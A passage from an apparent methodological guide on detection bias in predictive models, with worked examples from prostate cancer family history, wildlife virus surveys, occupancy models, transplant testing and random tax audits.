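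False positives complicate the rule. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* shows that the recorded risk then includes both the true cases that doctors detect and the healthy people they wrongly record as ill. Suppose 1% of people in each of two groups are ill and doctors detect half of the cases in each. If doctors also wrongly record 0.3% of the healthy people in the closely watched group as ill, and 0.1% in the other, the recorded risks are about 0.80% and 0.60%. The observed ratio is 1.33, although both the true ratio and the detection ratio are 1.

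VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove a more general rule that allows for this. If the true ratio is at least 1, it is no smaller than the observed ratio divided by the larger of the detection ratio and the ratio of the false-positive rates. Bias can therefore explain away an observed ratio of 2 only if at least one of those ratios is 2 or more. The developer doesn't need to know how common the condition is. However, the rule gives only a lower limit, which can be too low to be useful. In the example with false alarms, the limit is 1.33 divided by 3, or 0.44, which rules nothing out.

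### When the predictor is a record of earlier events

Many strong predictors are records of the past, such as a previous stroke, a violation at the last inspection or a relative's cancer. The record exists only if someone found the earlier event, and it often makes people look harder for the next one. Sharvit and Mandel (2026), in *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection*, model this loop, which can also arise with police patrols. Their model works as follows:

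1. Time is divided into intervals, such as years or generations.
2. In each interval, a person has a new event with probability q, which may depend on the person's *true* history.
3. If the event happens, someone detects it with probability p, which depends on the *recorded* history, because doctors can act only on what they know.
4. A detected event enters the recorded history and so affects p in the next interval. A missed event changes only the true history.

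In the simplest version, a person's history records only whether they had an event in the previous interval. People who had one, whether or not it was recorded, have a new event with probability q₁, and everyone else with probability q₂. Doctors detect a new event with probability p₁ if the previous one is on record, and with probability p₂ otherwise. Someone whose previous event went undetected looks the same in the records as someone who didn't have one.

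The formula for the observed ratio can be written as

observed ratio = (q₁ / q₂) × (p₁ / p₂) × (q₂ / q̄)

where q̄ is the average true risk among people with no event on record. The first two factors are the simple rule. The third allows for people whose earlier events were missed. If a past event raises the risk of another, those people push q̄ above q₂ and make the observed ratio smaller.

Suppose 1,000 of 8,000 people have had a recent event, and doctors recorded half of those events. If the risk of a new event is 30% after a recent one and 10% otherwise, the true risk ratio is 3.

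| | Recent event on record | No recent event on record | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 7,500, including 500 whose event was missed | |
| New events | 150 (30%) | 850 (11.3%) | 2.6 |
| Recorded, if doctors detect half in both groups | 75 (15%) | 425 (5.7%) | 2.6 |
| Recorded, if doctors detect 80% in the first group and half in the second | 120 (24%) | 425 (5.7%) | 4.2 |

Uniform under-detection weakens the association because the missed events put 500 high-risk people into the comparison group. It wouldn't weaken the association for a predictor such as blood type, which doesn't depend on anyone having found an earlier case. Watching people with a known history more closely strengthens the association and soon outweighs the weakening. The two errors cancel when doctors detect about 57% of new events in the first group. The file would then show the correct ratio of 3,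 even though doctors had missed nearly half of all new events.

### How large the distortion can get

Sharvit and Mandel also calculated the long-run results for a version with five history states, ranging from an event in the latest interval to no event in the last four. They compared four detection patterns. In each pattern, the five detection probabilities average 0.35, but the patterns differ in how steeply the probabilities fall as time since the last recorded event increases. The table gives the observed ratio between people with an event on record in the latest interval and people with none in the last four.

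| Detection probability, from latest interval to no recorded event | Equal true risk (true ratio 1) | Rare event (true ratio 3) | Common event (true ratio 1.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 throughout | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.25 |
| 0.40 falling to 0.30 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 1.65 |
| 0.65 falling to 0.13 | 5.0 | 14.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.85 falling to 0.05 | 17.0 | 48.7 | 20.2 |

When the true risk is equal, the observed ratio is the first detection probability divided by the last. For example, the 17 is 0.85 divided by 0.05, no matter how common the event is. A ratio that large therefore requires a 17-fold gap in detection, far larger than any in the prostate cancer data below.

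The shared mean of 0.35 also doesn't make the patterns fully comparable, because it weights each history state equally, however many people are in it. When events are rare, almost everyone is in the last state. With a risk of 1% per interval, the uniform pattern records 35% of events and the steepest pattern only about 5%. A clinic that moved from the uniform pattern to the steepest would miss many more cases overall, as well as distorting the ratio.

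The other two columns show when the simple rule is good enough. For the rare event, with a risk of 1% to 3% per interval, multiplying the true ratio by the detection ratio gives 3, 4, 15 and 51, all within 5% of the model's results. For the common event, with a risk of 29% to 45%, the rule's answers are 24% to 31% too high, because many more people in the comparison group have a past event that nobody recorded.

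### Family history and prostate cancer

Men whose father or brother had prostate cancer are more likely to be diagnosed with it. Guidelines also advise these men to consider earlier screening with a blood test for PSA (prostate-specific antigen, a protein made by the prostate). Sharvit and Mandel used their two-state model to estimate how much of the association would remain after accounting for this extra testing.

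The observed figure comes from *Family History and Prostate Cancer Risk* (Lesko, Rosenberg and Shapiro, 1996), which compared 563 men with prostate cancer to 703 men without it. The detection probability for men with no known family history comes from National Cancer Institute data on how many American men have PSA tests.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed odds ratio | 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.3) | Massachusetts men under 70, 1992 to 1994 |
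| Detection without known family history | 0.38 | Share of US men aged 55 to 69 who had a PSA test in the past year, 2023 |
| Detection with known family history | 0.52 | The 0.38, raised to match a survey's odds ratio of 1.8 for ever having had a PSA test |
| Yearly risk without family history | 3% | Undiagnosed cancer found at autopsy in 29% of men in their sixties |

The 0.52 is calculated from the odds of a test. A probability of 0.38 means odds of 0.38 to 0.62, or 0.61. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.8 gives odds of 1.10, which correspond to a probability of 0.52. The detection ratio is therefore only about 1.37 (0.52/0.38). Using the odds ratio instead would remove too much of the association, because testing is too common for the two ratios to be close.

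With these inputs, the model gives an implied true ratio of about 1.69, with an interval from 1.24 to 2.46. The simple rule gives nearly the same answer, since dividing 2.3 by 1.37 gives 1.68, and dividing the ends of the confidence interval by 1.37 gives 1.24 and 2.41. If detection had been the same for all men, the model would put the true ratio at about 2.4, slightly above 2.3, because some men with no known family history had relatives with undetected cancer.

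Sharvit and Mandel then varied the yearly risk from 2% to 4% and the detection probability for men without a family history from 0.33 to 0.43. The median stayed at about 1.69, but the interval widened to between 1.07 and 2.79. A hand calculation gives a similar range. With a detection probability of 0.52 for men with a family history, the detection ratio ranges from 1.21 to 1.58, and the rule gives 1.08 to 2.73.

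Part of that widening comes from holding the 0.52 fixed, although it was derived from the 0.38 and should arguably move with it. If the odds ratio of 1.8 is held fixed instead, the detection ratio ranges only from 1.34 to 1.42, and the rule gives an interval of about 1.19 to 2.46. Neither interval is a confidence interval for the true effect of family history, because each depends on assumptions about detection that the cancer data can't confirm.

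### Weak points in the inputs

The inputs describe different men at different times. The cancer cases date from the early 1990s, when PSA testing was new, but the testing rate is from 2023, so Sharvit and Mandel present the calculation as an illustration. The model also assumes that testing habits had been stable long enough to reach a long-run balance, which is doubtful for the early 1990s.

A more serious problem is that testing rates differ from detection rates. The National Cancer Institute counts any PSA test, including tests to follow up symptoms or an earlier diagnosis, and calls its figure an overestimate of screening. Some men are also diagnosed without screening. If doctors detect 80% of cancers in tested men and 20% in untested men, the detection probabilities are 51% with a family history and 43% without. The detection ratio then falls from 1.37 to 1.20, and the implied true ratio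 rises to 1.92. But doctors may be quicker to order a biopsy for a man with a family history, which would raise the detection ratio.

The 3% is a yearly risk, but a family history covers a relative's whole life. Over a lifetime, many more fathers and brothers have cancers that nobody finds, so the comparison group probably contains more hidden family history than the model allows for. That would make the true ratio higher than 1.69.

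The 3% also includes small cancers that would never have caused harm. An overseer who cares only about dangerous cancers needs different inputs, because those cancers are more likely to be diagnosed with or without screening.

The model assumes no false positives in either the family history or the diagnosis. Lesko and colleagues relied on what men reported, and a man who has just been diagnosed may be more likely to find out about a relative's cancer. VanderWeele and Li give a similar limit for a predictor whose accuracy depends on the outcome, but it requires more assumptions.

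### Compare the answer with better data

Other studies of prostate cancer can help check whether 1.69 is reasonable. The best comparison is a Swiss screening trial that gave every participant a PSA test every four years and used the same PSA threshold for biopsy. BJUI's *FH as a risk factor for PCa* reports that 18% of the 334 men with a family history were diagnosed, compared with 12% of the other 4,598.

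*Risk factors for low‐risk prostate cancer* (Okwor, Raitanen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Finnish trial. Among men who attended screening, family history was associated with 1.61 times the rate of low-risk cancer and 1.25 times the rate of high-risk cancer. Both associations were weaker when the analysis counted only cancers found by the trial's own screening. *Familial risks in prostate cancer between brothers and half-brothers* (Hemminki, Zitricky and colleagues, 2026) used Swedish national records. A man's risk was 3.4 times the usual level in the year after his brother's diagnosis, but about twice that level from seven years onwards, the period the researchers considered least affected by detection bias. *Family history of breast or prostate cancer and prostate cancer risk* (Barber, Gerke and colleagues, 2018) analysed lethal cancers separately, because they are harder to miss.

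| Evidence | Ratio for family history (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Swiss trial, all men on the same testing schedule | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.2) |
| Finnish trial, low-risk cancers found by its screening | 1.22 (0.87 to 1.71) |
| Finnish trial, high-risk cancers found by its screening | 1.09 (0.82 to 1.45) |
| Swedish brothers, seven or more years after the first diagnosis | 2.06 (1.99 to 2.13) |
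| Lethal cancers only | 1.72 (1.25 to 2.38) |

The Swiss figure, an odds ratio, is close to the model's result, but its interval is wide enough to include many other values. The Finnish estimates are lower and rest on only 88 cancers in men with a family history. They may also be too low, because the trial could not newly detect cancer in men already diagnosed through private tests.

Detection is unlikely to explain the whole association. Barber and colleagues found almost the same increase for lethal cancers (72%) as for all prostate cancers (68%), whereas extra testing should mainly add harmless ones. In Sweden, the excess risk for half-brothers was about half that for full brothers, as one would expect if shared genes were responsible. This evidence is weaker because half-brothers may also be less likely to hear about each other's diagnoses. Lesko and colleagues had also found the association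 in men diagnosed because of symptoms.

Family history probably does predict prostate cancer, but less strongly than the original estimate of 2.3. The evidence that it predicts aggressive disease is less consistent. In the Swiss trial, family history predicted prostate cancer overall but did not independently predict higher-grade cancer.

### Report a range and a tipping point

A developer who has no such studies to check against should report the implied true ratio for several detection ratios, not just the one that seems most likely. For the prostate example, the simple rule gives:

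| Detection ratio | Reason to consider it | Implied true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Equal detection | 2.3 (1.7 to 3.3) |
| 1.2 | Many untested men are diagnosed too | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.8) |
| 1.37 | Sharvit and Mandel's estimate | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.4) |
| 1.5 | British testing rates | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.2) |
| 1.7 | Interval reaches 1 | 1.4 (1.0 to 1.9) |
| 2.3 | Association vanishes | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.4) |

The British rates come from *Lifestyle factors and prostate-specific antigen (PSA) testing in UK Biobank* (Littlejohns, Travis and colleagues, 2016). Among men with a father or brother who had had prostate cancer, 42.2% had ever had a PSA test, compared with 28.1% of men with no family history of the disease.

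The last two rows are *tipping points*. For the association to vanish, doctors would have to be 2.3 times as likely to detect a cancer in men with a known family history as in other men. If they find 38% of cancers in other men, they would have to find 87% in men with a known family history. If they find more than about 43% in other men, detection alone can't explain the whole association. But a detection ratio of only 1.7 would bring the lower end of the interval down to 1, so the developer should report both tipping points.

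Even when a predictor has a reassuring tipping point, detection can explain much of its apparent strength. More testing can produce an association that grows with the number of affected relatives, which people often treat as a sign of a real effect. Lesko and colleagues found odds ratios of 2.2 for one relative and 3.9 for two or more. In the British data, 73% of men with both an affected father and an affected brother had been tested, 2.6 times the rate for men with no family history. Dividing each odds ratio by the matching testing ratio gives about 1.5 in both cases. The calculation is rough because the testing rates are not adjusted for age, but testing alone could account for most of the increase in the odds ratio.

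The range of detection ratios has to come from outside the data set. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains that researchers can't estimate such values from the observed data and usually take them from sources such as validation studies, which compare records with a more accurate measurement. Even a small chart review can help if it covers people with and without the predictor. The developer should choose the range before calculating anything, because it is easy to find a detection ratio that justifies keeping or dropping a predictor.

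When a model has many predictors, the detection ratio for one of them has to compare cases that are alike on all the others. Chicago's restaurant model, for example, included the inspector's cluster as well as past violations, so an overseer judging the coefficient for past violations would need to know how much inspectors in the same cluster differ in strictness.

If several inputs are uncertain, the developer can draw their values at random from plausible ranges thousands of times and report the spread of results. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes such a method for diagnosis codes, which also allows for random error. The result can look more objective than it is, because someone chose the ranges.

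When there are few cases, a tipping point may be easier to judge if it is expressed as a number of records. *The reporting phenotype of penile fracture after collagenase clostridium histolyticum*, which studies reports of a drug's side effects, reclassified up to 80 reports to see how many changes would alter its findings. It notes that this measures how fragile a finding is, not how many reports were wrong.

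Overseers will usually have to ask for these calculations. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials*, a review of trials that compare treated patients with people from outside the trial, found that only two trials (1.1%) had done any quantitative bias analysis. Both analyses dealt with confounding rather than detection.

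## Separate how common something is from how often it is found

A sensitivity analysis shows what the results would be under an assumed detection ratio. Other methods estimate detection from data, or try to cancel its effect, to measure how common the target really is. All of them need extra information, extra assumptions or both. The table starts with the methods that require the most assumptions.

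| Remedy | Extra data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the suspect predictor | None | It affects only detection, and no other variable carries the same signal |
| Adjust for effort | A measure of effort for every person or place | The measure is accurate, and people didn't look harder because of what they had found |
| Match comparison points to effort | Other records from the same observers | Those records show where people looked, not where things are common |
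| Learn from confirmed and unlabelled cases | An estimate of the detection probability | Detection doesn't vary with the predictors |
| Weight for visits | Each person's history of visits | Recorded facts explain who visits and when |
| Repeat the examination | Two or more independent looks at the same places | Nothing changes between looks, and cases are equally easy to find |
| Random check | Examinations of people chosen by lot | Those chosen take part, and the examination is accurate |

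### Why deleting the suspect predictor often fails

When an overseer learns that a predictor reflects detection, asking the developer to remove it often isn't enough, as research on animal viruses shows. To predict which wild animals carry viruses that could infect people, scientists train models on lists of the viruses already found in each species. A species that nobody has tested has no known viruses. The studies in *WILDbase*, a database of wildlife disease research in Europe, covered an average of only 26% of the possible pairs of animal and pathogen, so a poorly studied species can easily be mistaken for a non-host.

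Guy, Ratcliffe and Mideo (2020), in *The influence of bat ecology on viral diversity and reservoir status*, modelled the number of virus families known in each of 747 bat species. They had no virus records for 540 of the species and entered those as zeros. In every model, the most influential predictor was the number of publications about the species. Using these models to look for undiscovered carriers would mostly have picked out well-studied bats. But they recognized that deleting the publication count would make the model rely more on traits correlated with it, such as lifespan and group size.

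They therefore removed the effect of publications from five numerical traits. If a bat lives for 20 years and its publication count predicts 15, the model receives only the difference of 5. This can't be done for categories, such as whether a species hibernates. A related category, the use of torpor (a state of lowered body temperature), became more important after the correction. Guy and colleagues suspect this happened because publications are related to hibernation.

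The correction also did not change the outcome. The 540 species recorded as zeros kept that value, whether researchers had tested them thoroughly or never caught one. Three of the six species that the model rated most likely to carry viruses had known viruses in another data set, which Guy and colleagues take as a sign that the model predicts well. This does show that some of the zeros were wrong. However, a species can have viruses in another data set only if someone has studied it, so the result provides little information about bats that nobody has tested.

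A developer can check whether the remaining variables still carry information about effort by using them to predict it. Glidden, Murran and colleagues (2023), in *Phylogenetic and biogeographical traits predict unrecognized hosts of zoonotic leishmaniasis*, did this for mammals that carry *Leishmania*, a parasite spread by sandflies. The animals' traits explained only 19% of the variation in publication counts for one group of parasites and 17% for the other, which is fairly good evidence that the traits weren't just proxies for effort.

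But Glidden and colleagues kept the publication count in the model, and it was the most important predictor for one of the two groups. Their list of likely new hosts in the Americas includes two very familiar animals, the red fox and the European rabbit. Both carry a *Leishmania* species in Europe, so the predictions may well be right. Still, an obscure rodent with the same traits would probably have got a lower score because fewer papers have been published about it.

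Dropping a predictor can also do harm. Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a variable that could affect the true risk of an outcome, its detection, or both. Dropping the variable made the model's errors more equal between groups when it affected only detection, but less equal when it affected only the true risk. When it affected both, it was better to drop a variable that raised the risk but lowered detection, and to keep one that raised both.

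The usual performance measures didn't show whether to keep or drop the variable. In one of Yan's simulations the variable affected only risk, and in another it affected only detection. In both, the difference in AUC between groups was the same with and without the variable, and calibration against the recorded outcomes looked more equal with it. The same thing happened with real data on patients who return to hospital within 30 days. People who live far away may go back to a different hospital, and the first hospital then has no record of the return. Yan assumed that living nearby affects only whether the first hospital sees the return, so dropping that variable should be the better choice, yet calibration looked better with it.

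The two hypothetical clinics show the same problem. In the clinic that misses cases, a model without the visit count (or anything that stands in for it) gives everyone a risk of 2.5%. This removes the false difference between frequent and rare visitors, but the estimate is still half the true risk of 5%, because deleting a predictor doesn't find the 250 missed patients. In the clinic that misses nobody, the same deletion removes a genuine predictor.

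### Adjust for effort and predict at one level of it

Instead of deleting a measure of effort, a developer can use it during training and then neutralise it:

1. Fit the model with the measure of effort as one of the predictors.
2. Set effort to the same value for every person, place or species.
3. Compare the predictions at that value.

Olival, Hosseini and colleagues (2017), in *Host and viral traits predict zoonotic spillover from mammals*, used this method on 2,805 known pairings of 754 mammal species with 586 viruses. Their best model for the number of viruses known in a wild species explained 49.2% of the deviance, a measure of how much the species differ. The number of disease-related publications accounted for 31.9 percentage points of that, and all the biological traits together accounted for 17.3. According to *Network embedding unveils the hidden interactions in the mammalian virome*,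 publication counts typically explain more of the variation in known viruses than any biological trait does.

Olival and colleagues then used the model to predict how many viruses would be known in each species if researchers had studied it as much as the red fox, the most studied wild species, with 1,477 disease-related publications. They subtracted the known viruses from this prediction to estimate how many were "missing." A little-studied animal can rank high on this estimate, which would be unlikely if the model used its actual publication count.

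The adjustment is only as good as the measure of effort, and the number of publications is a rough measure. A publication may describe one animal or a thousand, and report tests for one virus or dozens. The number of animals tested would be a better measure, but VIRION, the largest open database of viruses and their hosts, doesn't include negative results. In *Host–virus association databases as tools for understanding viral spillover at varying scales*, Lindsley, Juman and colleagues (2026) went back to 19 field studies behind VIRION's entries on Ebola-type viruses. Fifteen of them had reported full negative results, which were lost when people compiled the positive findings. A newer database, PHAROS, includes negative results.

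Few species have close to 1,477 publications, so the predictions for most species depend on how the model extends a curve. Olival and colleagues warn that their estimates are relative, not absolute. The estimates also can't account for viruses that nobody has detected in any species.

A harder problem arises when research effort responds to discoveries. After the SARS epidemic of 2002, researchers went looking for viruses in bats and found many. If scientists study a species *because* it carries viruses, its publication count is partly a result of the thing they want to predict, and adjusting for that count removes some of the real difference between species. Gibb, Albery and colleagues (2022), in *Mammal virus diversity estimates are unstable due to accelerating discovery effort*, ranked bat species by the number of viruses known in each year and compared each ranking with the one for 2018.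 The correlation was 0.59 for 2010 and only 0.28 for 2001 (1 would mean an identical order). They found little sign that discovery was slowing in any group of mammals.

Using a share instead of a count can cancel some of the effect of research effort, much as the share of positive tests did earlier. Olival and colleagues also modelled the share of each species' known viruses that infect humans. This model explained 33% of the deviance, and biological traits accounted for 30 of those 33 percentage points. Bats had a higher share of such viruses in this model than any other order of mammals.

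In *Viral zoonotic risk is homogenous among taxonomic orders*, Mollentze and Streicker (2020) instead found that the proportion of viruses that infect humans varied very little between orders of mammals and birds. Orders with more human-infecting viruses had more viruses overall, and orders with more viruses had more species. But the relationship between the number of species and the number of viruses is also sensitive to research effort. Gibb and colleagues could detect it clearly only in data from 2010 onwards.

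Shares can also reflect how researchers searched. If they test an animal mainly for viruses already known from humans, a high share of the viruses they find will infect humans. Olival and colleagues suspect that this happened with marsupials. "Adjusted for research effort" can therefore refer to different methods that give different results, so an overseer should ask which measure the developer used and why the effort differed.

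A developer can cut the data down to equal effort instead of modelling the effect of effort. *Recent evolutionary origin and localized diversity hotspots of mammalian coronaviruses* describes dropping every host species with fewer than three virus records, drawing three records at random for each of the others, and repeating the draw 50 times. Only 46 host species remained. This is a good way to check whether a pattern among well-studied species is due to unequal study, but it gives no information about the least-studied species because it drops them.

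### Match the comparison points to where people looked

Maps of where a species lives often start from sightings alone. To fit a model, the developer compares the sightings with other locations, usually *background points* picked at random from the whole region. Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009) point out in *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models* that people record wildlife mostly in places that are easy to reach, so some kinds of places make up a much larger share of the sightings than of the random points.

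Imagine a region with 1,000 map squares near roads and 9,000 remote ones, where a bird lives in 20% of each. Birdwatchers visit 500 squares near roads and 500 remote ones and find the bird wherever it lives, which gives 100 sightings from each group. There are then 100 sightings per 1,000 squares near roads but only about 11 per 1,000 remote squares, so a model with random background points would make squares near roads look nine times as suitable for the bird.

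Phillips and colleagues propose choosing background points with the same bias as the sightings. If there is no record of which squares birdwatchers visited, their sightings of other birds can roughly substitute for one. Suppose half of all bird sightings, and half of this bird's sightings, come from near roads. Half of the background points will then also come from near roads, so the false preference for roads disappears. The method helped most where the sightings were most strongly biased.

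The method gives wrong results when the other species really are more common in some places. Suppose birdwatchers put in equal effort everywhere, but remote squares have twice as many birds of other kinds as squares near roads. Two-thirds of the background points would then be remote, and our bird, which is equally common in both, would seem twice as common near roads. The controls in the oestrogen dispute had a similar flaw, since oestrogen also brought healthy women in for examination.

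Matching the background also can't show how common the species is overall. rspatial's *Absence and background points* explains that surveys that record absences show where people looked and how often they found the species there, which a file of sightings doesn't show. If the birdwatchers had noted the 800 squares where they saw nothing, dividing the number of squares with sightings by the total number searched would have given the correct 20%.

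### Learn from confirmed cases and unlabelled ones

Medical records are like a file of sightings, since a missing diagnosis doesn't show that a person is healthy. *Positive-unlabelled learning* therefore treats the data as confirmed cases and people whose status is unknown.

Elkan and Noto's well-known 2008 version assumes that every true case has the same chance, c, of being labeled, whatever the person's features. Recorded risk is then c times true risk, so the developer can divide by c to get the true risk. If doctors detect half of all cases, a recorded risk of 3% means a true risk of 6%.

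Dividing every risk by the same number doesn't change the order of the risks or the ratios between them. In the clinic that misses cases, doctors find half of the ill patients overall, so the correction turns recorded risks of 4% and 1% into 8% and 2%. The true risk is 5% in both groups. Frequent visitors still appear to have four times the risk because their illness is detected more often, and the method assumes equal detection. This version doesn't help an overseer who is worried about a particular predictor.

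The developer also has to estimate c. Elkan and Noto proposed averaging the model's scores for known cases that it hadn't trained on, which works when the features of a known case leave no doubt that it is one. The clinic's features don't meet that condition. The average score of the recorded cases would be 3.4%, and dividing frequent visitors' scores by it would give them a risk of 118%, which is obviously wrong. With richer data, an equally large error could look plausible.

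Different combinations of true risk and detection can produce the same records, as in the example of the two clinics. So whatever formula it uses for c, no algorithm can separate risk from detection without an assumption or data from elsewhere. Some newer methods let detection vary with the features, but Yan warns that they often rest on strong assumptions that may not hold in real health records.

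Yan's own approach uses outside data from insurance claims, which can show that a patient returned to any hospital, not just the one under study. Yan reweighted the patients in the claims data to resemble the hospital's patients and compared the rates of return, which does not require linking individual patients. If the hospital had recorded a return for 12% of its patients and the reweighted claims showed 16%, the hospital would be recording about 75% of the returns. Repeating the calculation separately for patients who live near the hospital and far from it shows whether detection differs between them. The method assumes that, after the reweighting, patients in the two sources have the same risk of returning.

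### Give less weight to people whom doctors see often

When patients have many records over time, those who come in most often contribute the most data, and people tend to come in when they're ill. *Inverse intensity weighting* is meant to correct for this. The developer first models how often each patient is expected to have a visit or test, given their history so far. Each record then gets a weight inversely proportional to that rate, so a result from a month with four expected tests counts a quarter as much as one from a month with a single expected test.

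Vader, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Informed presence in electronic health record data*, used it to study 271 children with organ transplants. They wanted to know whether steroids were associated with cytomegalovirus in the blood, a common infection after transplants. Doctors tested some children for the virus much more often than others.

| Analysis | Rate ratio for steroids (95% confidence interval) |
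|---|---|
| All tests count equally | 1.83 (1.02 to 3.28) |
| Weighted by expected testing | 1.37 (0.73 to 2.57) |
| Repeated random thinning of the tests | 1.40 (0.73 to 2.68) |

After weighting, the excess rate among children on steroids fell from 83% to 37%, and the interval now included 1. Vader and colleagues had expected a fall of this kind. But the study can't show that 1.37 is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true ratio and both intervals are wide. Both include a doubling, and the second also includes no association, as the first very nearly does. The third row's agreement with the second is reassuring about the calculation but less so about the assumptions, because both methods use a model of who got tested.

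The main assumption of weighting is that the recorded history explains well enough who gets tested. If a mother rings the clinic because her child looks pale, and nobody writes that down, the weights can't account for its effect on whether the child is tested. Weighting also can't represent a kind of patient who never comes in, because there are no records to weight.

Yang, Shi and Mukherjee (2026) describe how illness affects both whether a patient visits and which tests the clinician orders at the visit. Correcting only for visits leaves the effect of illness on the clinician's choice uncorrected. Suppose a certain kind of patient has a 50% chance of visiting in a given month and a 20% chance of getting the blood test at a visit. Only 10% of such patients have a result for that month, so each result has to stand for ten patients. If the developer corrected only for visits, it would stand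 for two.

### Look more than once

Ecologists often have to estimate how many places a species lives in when observers overlook it on some visits. *Occupancy models* do this using repeated visits to each place, because the pattern of hits and misses shows how often observers overlook the species.

Suppose observers visit 100 forest sites twice. They find a frog on both visits at 15 sites, on one visit at 30, and never at 55. A simple count puts the frog at 45% of the sites. Now write ψ for the share of sites where the frog really lives and p for the chance of finding it there on one visit. If the visits are independent,

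share found twice = ψ × p² = 0.15

share found once = ψ × 2p(1 − p) = 0.30

Dividing the second line by the first removes ψ and leaves 2(1 − p)/p = 2, so p is 0.5. Then ψ is 0.15/0.25, or 60%. The observers overlooked the frog at 15 of the 60 sites where it lives, which matches the one-in-four chance of missing it on both visits. With only 100 sites, the 95% confidence interval for ψ is wide, from about 42% to 78%.

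To see whether habitat predicts the frog, the ecologists would repeat this calculation for each habitat. In open grassland, where a frog is easier to spot, the counts might look like this:

| | Forest | Grassland |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 100 | 100 |
| Found twice, once, never | 15, 30, 55 | 32, 16, 52 |
| Share of sites where observers found it | 45% | 48% |
| Estimated detection per visit | 0.5 | 0.8 |
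| Estimated share of sites where it lives | 60% | 50% |

A model trained on whether anyone found the frog would give grassland a slightly higher probability than forest, while the occupancy estimates are higher for forest. In a real study, researchers would need more sites to be confident of a difference this small. Unlike positive-unlabelled learning with a constant c, this method can reverse the order of two groups, because it estimates detection separately in each.

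It has four main assumptions: the frog doesn't move into or out of a site between visits, observers never report it where it's absent, the visits are independent, and the frog is equally easy to find at every occupied site in the group. If 5% of visits to empty forest sites produced a false report, the estimate would rise from 60% to about 68%.

Observations in medicine are often not independent. Suppose the second observer knows where the first one found the frog and searches harder there, so that the chance of finding it again is 80%. The observers would then find it twice at 24 sites and once at 21. The calculation would put detection at 0.70 and occupancy at only 50%, although the frog still lives at 60% of the sites. A doctor who reads an earlier diagnosis in the file before examining the patient is like that second observer, so two entries in a medical record are rarely independent.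 Two radiologists who read the same scan without seeing each other's notes are much closer to independent.

The assumption of equal visibility is the hardest to check. If the frog also lived at 20 more sites where it hides so well that no visitor could find it, the counts would be the same but the true figure would be 80%. Repeated visits only show how often people miss things they are able to find. Similarly, repeating a scan can't reveal a tumour that never shows up on that kind of scan.

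### Examine people chosen by lot

Choosing people at random removes the need to model who gets examined. Suppose each hypothetical clinic randomly selects 1,000 frequent visitors and 1,000 infrequent visitors and gives them all the same accurate examination.

| | Clinic that misses cases | Clinic that misses nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among 1,000 frequent visitors | About 50 | About 40 |
| Cases among 1,000 rare visitors | About 50 | About 10 |
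| Risk ratio in the random check | 1 | 4 |
| Risk ratio in the records | 4 | 4 |

With 50 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.7 to 1.5, which excludes the recorded ratio of 4. A much smaller check, with 200 people and 10 cases in each group, gives an interval of about 0.4 to 2.3. This also excludes 4, but it doesn't rule out a real difference of moderate size.

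The clinic also learns its detection probabilities. About 40 of the 50 ill people among the frequent visitors will already have the diagnosis on file, compared with about 10 of the 50 among the rare visitors. The detection probabilities are therefore about 80% and 20%, which the developer would otherwise have had to guess for a sensitivity analysis. The developer can also test the existing model on the people drawn by lot to see whether it predicts the illness or only the diagnosis.

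Tax authorities have long used random checks. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) mostly audits returns that look suspicious, so a model trained on those audits would learn mainly about people who resemble earlier suspects. For this reason, the IRS has also audited random samples of returns within income and business groups, which gives tax cheats who don't look suspicious a known chance of being included. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits.

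Random selection doesn't make an audit accurate. An auditor can overlook cash income in a randomly chosen return as easily as in any other, so the IRS adds an estimate of what its auditors missed. If auditors are better at finding some kinds of underpayment than others, a predictor can still reflect detection even in a random sample.

People who don't take part cause a different problem. If 950 of the frequent visitors come for their examination but only 500 of the rare visitors do, the clinic can't tell what it would have found in the other 500, who may have stayed away because they're healthy or too ill to travel. An overseer should ask how many of the people chosen in each group took part, and whether the clinic tried to reach the rest.

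Virus research has no large-scale check of this kind. *Making sense of the virome in light of evolution and ecology* recommends that researchers decide in advance which species and how many animals to sample, instead of sampling haphazardly. A planned sample isn't necessarily random, but it keeps the hope of finding a virus from influencing the decision to look for one.

### When chance decides who gets tested

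Sometimes the amount of testing varies for reasons that have little to do with the patient. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this variation in a study of heart attacks covering 246,265 emergency visits to one large US hospital. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the heart's arteries, in only 2.9% of the visits. The researchers trained a model to predict which of those tests would lead to treatment for a blockage.

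The model gave implausible results when applied to patients whom doctors had not tested. In the patients held back from training, doctors' tests had found 266 blockages. The model's predictions implied that testing the remaining high-risk patients would find 2,738 more. Doctors had information that the model lacked. When the researchers added electrocardiograms for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones. The model, trained on tested people, had greatly exaggerated the risk of people whom doctors had good reasons not to test.

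Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to the untested patients. Among the 0.15% the model rated highest, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, above the 2% at which guidelines recommend considering a test. Except for deaths, the hospital could count these events only if the patient returned to the same health system, so the true figure may be higher. The model had overestimated the number of blockages, but some of the patients it picked out were in danger.

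For more direct evidence, the researchers compared shifts at the same hour and on the same day of the week. Some triage teams, the staff who first assess patients, sent more people for testing than others, and which team a patient saw depended largely on when the patient arrived. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease, and their predicted risk was almost the same.

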